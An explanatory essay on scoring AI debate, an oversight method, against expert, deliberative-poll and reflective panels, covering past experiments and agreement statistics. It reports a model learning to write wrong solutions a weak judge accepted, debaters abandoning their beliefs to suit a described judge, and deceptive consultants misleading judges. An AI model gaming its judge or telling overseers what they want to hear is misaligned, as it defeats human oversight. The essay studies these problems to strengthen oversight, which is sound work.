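# Scoring AI debate against expert and reflective reference panels

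## AI debate and the missing answer key

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and gives a verdict on which answer wins. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, while working at OpenAI. Language models were then too weak to test it, as Quanta Magazine recounts, so the three relied on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment.

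Later researchers ran debates, nearly always on questions with a ground truth, meaning an answer they knew to be right independently of the debate. Many questions of value, policy and strategy have no known answer to check a verdict against. One proposal is to use a reference panel's answers as a proxy answer key and score a verdict as right when it matches them. The panel could be specialists in the subject, citizens who answer a survey after deliberating, or a small group that has spent a long time thinking.

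### How a debate works

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) illustrates AI debate with the example of advising someone on where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The traveller, who is also the judge, has a hunch about both places but knows little about either. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali debater answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The Alaska debater has no reply, and Bali wins.

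The debate covered only one of many possible lines of argument. But if the Alaska debater is skilled, it chose the passport argument because it expected that line to do best, so the argument's defeat is evidence that the others would have failed too. A short debate could therefore stand in for an inquiry far too long for the judge to follow. The debaters train only to win, as game-playing systems do on Go, and nothing rewards them for telling the truth except the judge's choice. Irving and Askell hypothesize that the best strategy will still be to give true and useful answers, because an honest debater's points should stay more consistent under attack.

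Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it, but they did not know which side people fall on. They pointed out that people can follow reasoning they could not have produced, so a judge willing to drop a bias once someone points it out may reach better answers than they would alone. But if a judge likes to hear a bias confirmed, the debaters will learn to appeal to that bias, and the judge may reach worse answers.

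Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Experimenters typically make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three sets of experiments and reports that judges are less accurate under this arrangement than under debate.

Such methods are needed for tasks that people cannot grade well. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute place tasks on a spectrum from crisp ones, such as proving a theorem, where anyone competent can check success and experts reliably agree, to fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, because a person's approval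 then does not show that the answer is correct. They list debate as a candidate remedy but doubt that existing versions are adequate, because these have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same errors.

### Testing a method meant for questions without answers

Irving and Askell saw early on that AI debate is hard to test. Debate is meant to settle questions for which no other source of truth exists. If one did exist, developers would train on it directly. But without one, nobody can measure whether a debate reached the right answer.

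A training experiment at Google DeepMind illustrates what an experimenter loses without an answer key. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's approval as the reward. Without debate, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell, because the stronger model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic, and then held up much better. The researchers could detect these differences because they had reference answers, which they kept out of the training and used only for marking. Without those answers, they would have seen only the judge's rising approval. Kenton and colleagues list "navigating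 subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks where methods like debate are most needed.

Irving and Askell list nine conditions that a good test task should meet. The experimenters must know the true answer, but the judge must not know it at first, and the false answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, who must still be able to check some facts. Ideally the task should also be realistic, and ethics is among the subjects they would like to reach. The other four conditions concern the length of a full proof, giveaway signs of lying such as tone of voice, the supply of questions and people, and known biases that a test might target. They admit that the conditions conflict with each other. For instance, an experiment on whether ethical bias distorts judgement leads towards subjects on which people disagree, where a reliable answer is hardest to find.

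Irving and Askell compromised by taking the answer from experts. Two people who know a field debate a question from it before a lay judge, one arguing honestly and the other lying. The experimenters choose a question whose answer the two debaters or their field agree on, so that they can tell which side is honest. Irving and Askell call this "only approximate truth" and consider it good enough for informative experiments.

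People at OpenAI tried this informally on the question of how fast a quantum computer could solve boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true. The question had no proven answer. Both debaters held the same view, but one argued against it, and every judge who read the transcript picked the honest debater. "Correct" here meant matching what two informed people believed, so the debaters were in effect a two-member reference panel. Irving and Askell do not offer the transcript as data. In an earlier attempt, the lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the dishonest debater.

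They also mention a partial answer key. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés, varying whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American, and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people would agree that the name should make no difference. An experimenter could therefore count a debate as an improvement if it made judges' decisions depend less on the name. This works only for the few contested questions where people agree on what should not matter.

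### Experiments that kept the key

Most later experimenters chose questions with a known answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used reading-comprehension questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Their instructions tell the judge to find the answer "designated as the correct one by the person who wrote the question", so even this answer key rests on the question writer's judgement, although anyone with the story can check it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave AI debaters the same information advantage over AI judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, reaching 75.6%, against 92.5% for an expert judge that could read the text. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial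 Claims*, studied claims about COVID-19 and climate change, but still used claims that they could mark for accuracy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why researchers keep to questions with objective answers. The study tested whether debate can correct people's prior beliefs. The subjects on which people hold the strongest beliefs, such as politically polarised ones, often lack an objective answer, so the researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, and wrote pairs of true and false statements about each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, but showed no real change among those in the consultancy condition (51.3% to 48.8%). Results for AI judges were mixed, and debate made some of them less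 accurate.

The same authors point out that an experimenter could still see whether a debate on a subjective question had changed the judges' views. A change would not necessarily mean they were judging better.

### One attempt on subjective questions

The group had already run into this difficulty in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which started with 300 subjective questions, made up of 250 moral scenarios from two existing datasets and 50 contentious questions of opinion. Four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, and a model's most frequent answer counted as its belief. The researchers then reworded the questions and discarded every one that any of the four models answered inconsistently, which left 145 scenarios. This filter makes the "beliefs" easier to interpret,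 but it may well have removed some of the most evenly balanced questions.

The four models then debated one another on all 145, in three turns of about 200 words each, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. In one format both debaters wrote at the same time, and in the other the second debater saw the first one's argument before replying. Before each debate in the turn-by-turn format, a model read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with that model's belief, and then chose which side to defend. The actual judge did not play the character described and had instructions to be objective. The researchers also ran consultancy sessions of the same length.

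The researchers could measure persuasiveness. They calculated each debater's win rate, the share of verdicts in its favor, and o3 scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is parity. They also computed Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players by their results against each other. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for their earlier answers than when they argued against them. The models often abandoned their earlier answers to suit the judge described to them. Speaking second gave a significant advantage in five of the six pairings.

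These figures don't measure whether a verdict was right. Carro and colleagues (2025) state that they could not compute judge accuracy because neither the judge nor the debaters had access to ground truth. They still conclude that their results support the premise behind debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But this conclusion depends on defining a lie as arguing against one's own belief, so a model arguing for a mistaken belief would have the same advantage as one arguing for a correct belief.

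The judge's consistency does not show whether its verdicts are correct either. Over repeated trials of the same scenario with different debaters, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same side 84.5% of the time when the debaters wrote simultaneously, 85.9% when they took turns, and 77.7% in consultancy. The researchers suspect that its prior beliefs played a substantial part. A judge that favors one side whoever is arguing could be consistently right or wrong, and telling which requires an answer from outside the debate.

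### Three places to borrow an answer

To tell good judges from bad ones, Irving and Askell had already suggested comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, with those of people who had more time to think, or with known expert judgement. They added that experimenters would still need a source of truth to find out whether any of these checks works. The panel proposal uses comparisons of this kind to score the debate.

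Suppose two AI systems debate whether a country should elect its legislature by ranked-choice voting. In this system, voters rank the candidates. If no one has a majority, the last-place candidate drops out and each ballot for that candidate goes to the voter's next choice. This repeats until someone has a majority. Suppose the judge decides that the country should adopt this system.

A specialist panel consists of people chosen for their knowledge of the subject, here perhaps twenty political scientists who study electoral systems. If most of them favour adoption, the verdict is scored as right. A precedent is sandwiching, a design for oversight experiments that Carro and colleagues (2026) describe, in which a non-expert works with an AI system of uncertain loyalty and both are compared against a human expert's performance. There is reason to defer to the political scientists on what happened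 in places that changed their rules, such as how many ballots were spoiled or how candidates campaigned. Their training gives them less authority on how much a simple ballot matters compared with a winner most voters can accept, which is also part of the question.

A deliberative poll would ask members of the public about ranked-choice voting after they had studied and discussed it. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the procedure, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the 1980s. The organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens. The participants then read vetted and balanced briefing material, discuss it in structured small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again. Their final answers would form the answer key. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran such a poll in 2022, in which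 582 Americans considered democratic reforms, including three proposals on ranked-choice voting versus first past the post. The result's authority rests on the claim that it shows what the whole public would think if it had the time and the information.

An extended-reflection group uses fewer people and gives them more time. A dozen people might spend several weeks on the voting question, reading the research, arguing with each other, and revising their written answers as objections come in. They need not start as specialists or resemble the population, because their answer would count for the work behind it. Such a group approximates the answer people would give with unlimited time and knowledge and without their biases. Irving and Askell, following philosophers, call this ideal "reflective equilibrium."

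The three might not agree. If the political scientists favoured adoption but the citizens, after their weekend of discussion, preferred to keep the ballot simple, the same verdict would be right by one answer key and wrong by the other.

### How far anyone has tried it

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have run AI debates on contested questions and scored the verdicts against any of these panels. Carro and colleagues (2026) describe their own earlier paper as the only debate experiment with subjective questions, but there is at least one other, and it came closer to using human answers as a key.

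In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) assembled ten datasets of questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and matters of taste. Each question had two defensible answers. Two copies of a model debated each question for three rounds, and a third copy chose a winner or declared a tie. The researchers counted ties because they held that a model should stay neutral where people are divided. On most kinds of question, the models took sides more often as debate judges than when they answered directly. Using other models as debaters made little difference to how often a judge declared a tie. Treating a tie as the correct outcome is a kind of answer key, and the researchers concede that it does not suit every disputed question.

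For some of the moral, causal and linguistic questions, they also had the spread of answers from up to a hundred human annotators per question. They compared that spread with the choices of models judging two prepared answers, but not with the verdicts of the debates. Comparing it with the verdicts would have been the closest thing to a trial of the method, although the annotators were crowdworkers and members of an online forum, not a specialist panel, a deliberative poll or an extended-reflection group.

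Hewitt and colleagues used deliberative polls as the standard for assessing the effect of one-to-one conversations with chatbots. In their experiment with 4,088 Americans, opinions after a chat tended to shift in the same direction as they had in earlier polls on the same 65 proposals. The AI systems did not debate each other, and the study measured changes in people's opinions, so there was no verdict to score.

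Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, compared how groups of five AI models and human citizens' assemblies reasoned about 12 topics and how varied their views were. The comparison involved no opposing sides and no judge. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, studied how readily AI models revised their views on 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum, chosen because they had divided commenters most. The models discussed each dilemma until they agreed or had gone four rounds. When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its initial answer in at most 3.1% of cases, while its partners changed theirs in 28% to 41%.

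Carro and colleagues (2026) plan a separate paper on debates about subjective questions. The measures they mention for it are bias and fairness.

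## What agreement with a panel does and does not measure

Raw agreement is the share of questions on which a debate's verdict matches the panel's answer. If AI systems debate 100 yes-or-no policy questions and the judge picks the panel's answer on 62 of them, raw agreement is 62%. Researchers would rather know how often the verdicts are right, but they can infer little about that from raw agreement alone, because the panel is sometimes wrong too, and sometimes on the same questions as the judge.

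Separating these possibilities requires assuming that each question has a right answer, even if nobody can look it up. Some questions of value may have no right answer, and on those, agreement shows only that the judge's opinions resemble the panel's.

### When the errors are independent

Let p be the share of questions that the panel gets right, and q the share that the verdicts get right. Suppose the errors are independent, so that a mistake by the panel makes a mistaken verdict neither more nor less likely. On a question with two answers, the panel and the verdict match if both are right, which happens on pq of the questions. They also match if both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. Raw agreement, A, is therefore

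A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If a panel is right 80% of the time, verdicts that are right 70% of the time agree with it on 62% of questions (56% where both are right and 6% where both are wrong). Perfect verdicts would agree with it on only 80%, since they differ from the panel wherever it errs. A second, equally accurate panel would agree with it on 68%. So 62% is a much better result than it seems when compared with 100%.

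If the researcher knows p, the formula can be turned round to recover the accuracy of the verdicts:

q = (A − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Here (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 gives back 70%. Medical researchers make similar corrections when they check a new test against an older, fallible one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two such methods, both of which require the accuracy of the older test. For contested questions, the panel's accuracy is usually a guess. If the researcher assumes the panel is right 80% of the time and it is really right 90% of the time, verdicts that are 70% accurate will agree with it 66% of the time, and the correction will put their accuracy at 77%.

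The correction becomes unreliable as p approaches one half, because 2p − 1 approaches zero. With a panel that is right 55% of the time, the worst possible verdicts score 45% and perfect ones 55%. On 200 questions, chance moves a score near 50% by about 3.5 points in either direction. After the correction, that is an uncertainty in q of about 6 points when the panel is 80% accurate and 35 points when it is 55% accurate. When p is one half, every set of verdicts scores 50% on average, and when p is lower, better verdicts get lower scores.

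### When the verdict repeats the panel's mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption. The judge and the panel may hold the same mistaken belief, and a shared error counts as agreement. Let c be the share of questions on which both are right. Then both are wrong on 1 − p − q + c of them, and adding the two gives

A = 1 − p − q + 2c

Independence is the special case in which c equals pq. The table shows how much the overlap matters for a panel that is right 80% of the time.

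| Verdicts | Accuracy (q) | Both right (c) | Raw agreement (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share none of the panel's errors | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Err independently of the panel | 70% | 56% | 62% |
| Repeat all the panel's errors | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Perfect | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Copy the panel | 80% | 80% | 100% |

A debate procedure that repeats every one of the panel's errors, and adds some of its own, beats a perfect procedure by ten points.

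Raw agreement still limits how far the verdicts' accuracy can be from the panel's. The two can differ in accuracy only through the questions on which they disagree, so q must lie within 1 − A of p. If the panel is 80% accurate and the score is 90%, the verdicts are between 70% and 90% accurate. If the score is 62%, they could be anywhere from 42% to 82% accurate. They cannot exceed 82% because the panel is wrong on only 20% of the questions, so at least 18 of the 38 points of disagreement must be the verdicts' own mistakes. High agreement shows that the judge is about as accurate as the panel, but the panel's accuracy has to be measured separately. A score higher than the panel's own accuracy is a warning, because independent errors cannot produce one if the panel is right more than half the time. A 90% score against an 80% accurate panel means that both were wrong together on at least 10%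 of the questions.

Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated the same problem for software that sorts cases into two classes. The simulated classifier was right 80% of the time, and the reference labels were wrong on 2%, 10% or 18% of cases. If the errors are independent, raw agreement works out to 79%, 74% and 69%. If the classifier repeats every error in the labels, agreement rises to 82%, 90% and 98%, so the classifier looks better as the labels get worse. Foody also simulated a classifier that was no better than a coin toss and repeated the errors in labels that were wrong on 30% of cases. Raw agreement in that case works out to 80%. The Matthews correlation coefficient, an accuracy measure that its advocates recommend as hard to inflate, was also high.

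*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often AI judges share errors by having models choose the better of two responses and checking their choices against trusted labels. Three leading models from different developers (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If a debate procedure's verdicts were 70% accurate and their errors had that correlation with the errors of an 80% accurate panel, the verdicts would agree with the panel about 83% of the time, again more than the 80% a perfect procedure would score. These correlations are between the errors of AI models, and the correlation between the errors of a debate's judge and a human panel could be lower or higher.

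A marker who shares a candidate's mistakes can rank that candidate above a better one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked AI models to mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which the researchers could check, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and Llama got 51%. Across all nine markers, a model got higher marks the more its mistakes resembled the marker's, after the researchers controlled for the model's accuracy.

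This problem is worst on questions with only two possible answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. That rate is always 100% on a two-answer question, because there is only one wrong answer to give. With four or five possible answers, a judge and a panel that are both wrong will sometimes choose different wrong answers, which lowers the agreement score, as it should.

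Measuring c requires ground truth. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of trusted examples for this. A panel study could do the same by mixing in some questions with known answers and measuring p, q and c on those. It would then have to assume that the figures carry over to the contested questions, where nobody could check them.

### Comparing two procedures

Researchers often need only a ranking, such as whether debate works better than consultancy. If the panel's errors are independent of the judge's, scoring by agreement with the panel preserves the ranking. When the panel is right with probability p, differences in accuracy are multiplied by 2p − 1. With a panel that is right 80% of the time, a 10-point gain in accuracy therefore appears as a 6-point gain in agreement, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many questions as it would with a perfect answer key.

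Errors that judges share with the panel can reverse the ranking. Suppose judges are 70% accurate and repeat every error of a panel that is 80% accurate, so they agree with the panel on 90% of questions. If a debate then corrects the judges' mistakes on 10% of the questions, their accuracy rises to 80%. Their agreement with the panel rises to 100% if the panel did not make those mistakes, but falls to 80% if it did. This is a problem for debate, which is meant to help judges overcome common mistakes.

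*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons of medical tests against an imperfect reference. The estimated difference between two tests was often fairly close to the true difference. It was badly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other's were not. Two versions of debate with the same judge probably share the panel's errors to a similar degree, so comparing them is fairly safe. If the panel relied on conventional opinion, it is riskier to compare a judge who has heard a debate with one who has only conventional opinion to go on.

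### Agreement by chance

A judge can also match a panel out of habit. Suppose the questions are proposals for reform and the panel says yes to 80% of them. A judge who says yes to 80% at random will match the panel on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If a debate's verdicts, also 80% yes, match on 74%, they have gained 6 points over guessing out of a possible 32. Cohen's kappa expresses this gain as a fraction:

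κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, κ = 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 is what guessing would give, and a negative value is worse than guessing. A judge who said yes to every proposal would reach 80% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.

Krippendorff's alpha does the same with disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which here is 1 − 0.26 / 0.32, again about 0.19. Alpha also works with more than two raters, missing answers and graded scales, so it suits measuring how far a panel's members agree with each other. But *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out that alpha does not distinguish systematic bias from random error.

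The size of the correction depends on how the researcher labels the answers. If the researcher had assigned the debaters to sides at random and recorded only whether the judge and the panel favoured the first debater or the second, each label would come up about half the time. Chance agreement would then be 50%, and the same 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48. Both kappas are correct, but the one based on yes-or-no labels is the one to use if the concern is that the judge approves of reform in general.

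Published comparisons of AI judges with people show that raw agreement can overstate how well they agree. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges on a benchmark with expert human judgements of chatbot answers, and found raw agreement of about 85% but a kappa of about 0.48. Some of that gap probably arises because the raw figure excludes every comparison that the human experts called a tie. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review in which AI judges matched health experts on 66% to 96% of items, cites one study with a smaller gap, where raw agreement was 80% and kappa was 0.59.

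Kappa can mislead in the other direction when nearly all the answers are the same. Suppose a panel says no to 2 proposals out of 100, and the judge says no to 2 different ones. They agree on 96, but chance agreement is slightly above 96%, so kappa is about −0.02. This happened in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which compared AI judges with human annotators on rule-breaking by coding agents. One judge had a kappa of 0.85 for one kind of violation but, despite high raw agreement, about −0.02 for a kind that hardly ever occurred. Statisticians also disagree about how to estimate chance agreement, which nobody observes directly, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* describes an alternative to Cohen's method. It is therefore sensible to report raw agreement and the frequency of each answer alongside kappa or alpha. *LLM Judges Inconsistently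 Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement with both coefficients for this reason.

None of this corrects for shared error. If yes and no are equally common, the 70% accurate procedure that repeats all the panel's errors gets a kappa of 0.8, while the perfect procedure gets 0.6. Goel and colleagues describe a statistic, error consistency, that distinguishes the two. It has the same form as kappa, but chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent sources with accuracies p and q, which is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The procedure with shared errors gets (0.90 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.74, and the perfect one gets 0. But to calculate it, the researcher must already know the accuracy of both the procedure and the panel.

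### Turning ratings into a score

Panel members often give ratings instead of a yes or no, so the researcher needs a rule for turning ratings into a proxy answer key. Suppose five members rate a proposal from 0 to 10 and give it 10, 10, 4, 4 and 4. The panel is in favour by the mean, which is 6.4, but against by majority, because three of the five ratings are below the midpoint of 5. Since the choice of rule can change which verdicts count as right, the researcher should fix it before seeing any verdicts. The researcher could also give partial credit for verdicts on questions that split the panel.

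If the judge gives ratings too, the researcher needs a way to measure their distance from the panel's ratings. Squared error, the obvious choice, rewards hedging, as Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) caution in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They compared AI models' ratings of philosophical critiques with experts' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the experts gave only 0s and 1s, a model that picked the right end 80% of the time would have an average squared error of 0.20. By answering 0.17 and 0.83 instead, it would cut that to about 0.16 without understanding the critiques any better. Few of the models they tested did better than they would have by giving every critique the average score.

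They therefore also use a measure based on ranking. It takes two critiques of the same text that the experts rated differently and checks whether the model puts them in the same order. The penalty for reversing a pair is the difference between the experts' ratings, so it is 0.02 for critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43, and 0.8 for critiques rated 0.9 and 0.1. A debate experiment could use the same measure by having the judge rate several rival policies after hearing them debated. But a ranking ignores how high the ratings are, so a judge who thinks every policy is excellent could rank them in the same order as a panel that thinks every one is harmful.

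The number of votes behind a key can also create false confidence. Twenty members answering 100 questions produce 2,000 votes, but if the members share errors, they do not provide 20 independent opinions on each question. Hossain and colleagues estimate that their main group of ten AI judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. By their formula, a group of any size with that correlation is worth at most about five. On one part of their data, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference between two sets of responses in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each item once. A panel study should likewise treat each question, rather than each vote, as one observation.

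### What to compare the score with

A score means little without a baseline, because a loss that looks low may be no better than chance. On Cooper and colleagues' ranking measure, random ratings get a loss of 0.173, while the best model, GPT-5, had an average loss of 0.080.

One useful comparison is with the judge's own answers before the debate. Carro and colleagues ask each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before and after. GPT-5.2 was right 90.4% of the time after reading debates, but it had been right 84.8% of the time before, so anyone looking only at the later figure would credit debate with knowledge the judge already had. When a panel supplies the answer key, researchers can count how many judges moved towards its answer and how many moved away. It is also useful to score a second panel against the first, since this shows what score equally good people would get.

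*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate consistently outperformed consultancy but noted that consultancy is probably a weak baseline. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that a win for debate over consultancy shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing the wrong side alone half the time.

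A deeper objection concerns judge accuracy itself. If the AI system picked an answer and the judge always believed it, judge accuracy would be excellent on simple questions, because current models usually tell the truth on them (in a small trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time). Yet this procedure involves no oversight, and the judge would believe a lying model just as readily.

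### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose to measure what the AI system gains by telling the truth. The researcher runs the procedure twice on each question. In one run the AI system argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer some probability, p_true. In the other run it argues for the false answer, and the judge ends up giving the false answer some probability, p_false. The agent score difference is

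ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

If the judge believes the truthful system with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities is about 0.29. The probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from different conversations. For a judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the difference is 0, which is the right score for no oversight. When two copies of one model debate and write simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript in both runs, so the measure is equivalent to measuring judge accuracy.

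In practice they prefer a version based on squared error, because logarithms become infinite when a probability reaches zero. As they write it, this version simplifies to twice the difference between p_true and p_false, so it runs from −2 to 2. They tried it on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as the debaters and consultants. The versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. A judge who heard nothing scored 1.24, and a judge who read one argument for one side scored 1.23. Consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. The judge was thus much easier to mislead after questioning a consultant than when left alone. Debate scored far higher than consultancy but only slightly higher than no help. The experiment was small and used easy problems.

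The researcher must know which answer is true to assign the two runs. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the framework could extend to answers with quality ratings instead of true or false labels. A panel could supply these ratings. In the simplest case, the panel's answer replaces the true one, and the measure becomes how much the AI system gains by arguing for what the panel believes.

Scoring against the panel's answer instead of the true one flips the sign of the score on questions the panel gets wrong. If debate favours the truth equally whether the panel is right or wrong, this multiplies the average score by 2p − 1, where p is the share of questions the panel gets right. A true score of 1.4 would then appear as 0.84 against an 80% panel. If the judge instead shares the same panel's errors, so that debate favours the truth by 1.4 where the panel is right and the falsehood by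 1.4 where it is wrong, the true average is 0.84 but the panel-based average is 1.4. Using the panel-based score as a training reward would teach a model to argue for the panel's answer, even where the panel is wrong.

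## Specialist panels and the tests of expertise

A specialist panel can serve as an answer key only if its members are right often enough. Nobody can measure their accuracy on the contested questions directly, so researchers have to infer it from what they know about the specialists, usually without being specialists themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed this position in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asking how a layperson who hears two experts disagree, and cannot follow the technical reasoning of either, could have good grounds for believing one over the other.

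### What a layperson can check

Goldman described five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to judge between experts. They can listen to the experts argue with each other, find out how many other experts agree with each, look at how qualified outsiders rate them (through degrees and accreditation, for example), look for interests and biases, and check their track records.

Experts' arguments give a layperson limited help in judging who knows more, because many of the premises are technical. Goldman thought a layperson could still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, and treat this as indirect evidence of who knows more. But a glib expert can give the same impression. AI debate already relies on this kind of evidence, so a panel is a more independent check if researchers choose its members on other grounds.

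Goldman also warned against simply counting the experts on each side. Suppose a second expert would endorse a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. The endorsement doubles the odds that the claim is true. If the second expert just repeats whatever the first one says, the second endorsement is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Twenty political scientists who all formed their view of ranked-choice voting from the same two studies add little evidence beyond those studies.

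Credentials have a similar weakness. A doctorate shows that other specialists approved of someone's work, so it doesn't protect against a mistake the whole field makes. Financial interests are easier to check. Researchers could exclude a political scientist who has taken money from a campaign for or against the reform.

Goldman thought that an expert's past record might be the best evidence of expertise. He argued that laypeople can check some of an expert's answers even when they could not have answered the questions themselves. For example, they cannot work out whether an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse is correct when it is made, but they can look at the sky on the day. Researchers could test political scientists in the same way by asking them, before a city's first ranked-choice election, what share of the ballots will be invalid. A good record on such questions is a reason to trust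 their other forecasts about elections, but little reason to trust their judgments about trade-offs between values, which election results cannot settle.

### Diagnoses, forecasts and dilemmas

Experts often answer from intuition, recognising a situation without working through it. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick judgements were good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed on when such judgements deserve trust. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the expert must have learned those cues through long practice with feedback. An expert can feel just as confident when neither condition holds.

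*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the evaluation company Forum AI, suggests that important tasks in diagnosis, intelligence analysis, legal reasoning and financial risk assessment may meet these conditions. That is plausible for only some of those tasks.

Dermatologists are well placed to judge whether a mole is cancerous because malignant moles tend to share visible features, a biopsy gives the answer within days or weeks, and a dermatologist sees thousands of moles in a career. A panel of dermatologists voting on a photograph would be a reasonable proxy answer key until the biopsy result arrived. Other doctors get much less feedback; an emergency doctor may never learn what happened to a patient sent home with a headache. A researcher choosing a medical panel should therefore ask whether its members have regularly learned of their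 mistakes on the kind of case being judged, since their job titles don't show this.

A specialist who forecasts whether two neighbouring countries will be at war in ten years' time can learn the result only three or four times in a career, and the world changes between one result and the next. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that on average they did little better than random guessing and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists in a region hardly beat well-informed people from other fields.

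In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and three co-authors scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. Goldfarb and colleagues also point to Tetlock's later work on "superforecasters", who combined structured methods with regular scoring and outperformed unaided experts. But most questions in those tournaments resolved within about a year, so the forecasters got prompt feedback, which ten-year forecasts don't provide. On evenly balanced long-range questions, a panel of political experts may be right only slightly more than half the time. The formulas in the previous section show that agreement with such a panel is almost no evidence that the verdicts are correct.

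A moral dilemma fails the test in a different way. Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and two patients, one who arrived first and one who is younger and more likely to survive. Doctors learn from experience which patients survive, so their predictions can be good. But no later result shows that the younger patient should have had the ventilator. Colleagues may praise or blame the decision, but that only teaches a doctor what colleagues think. Moral philosophers get no better feedback, and their intuitions can change with the order in which they read the cases. Whether moral experts exist is disputed.

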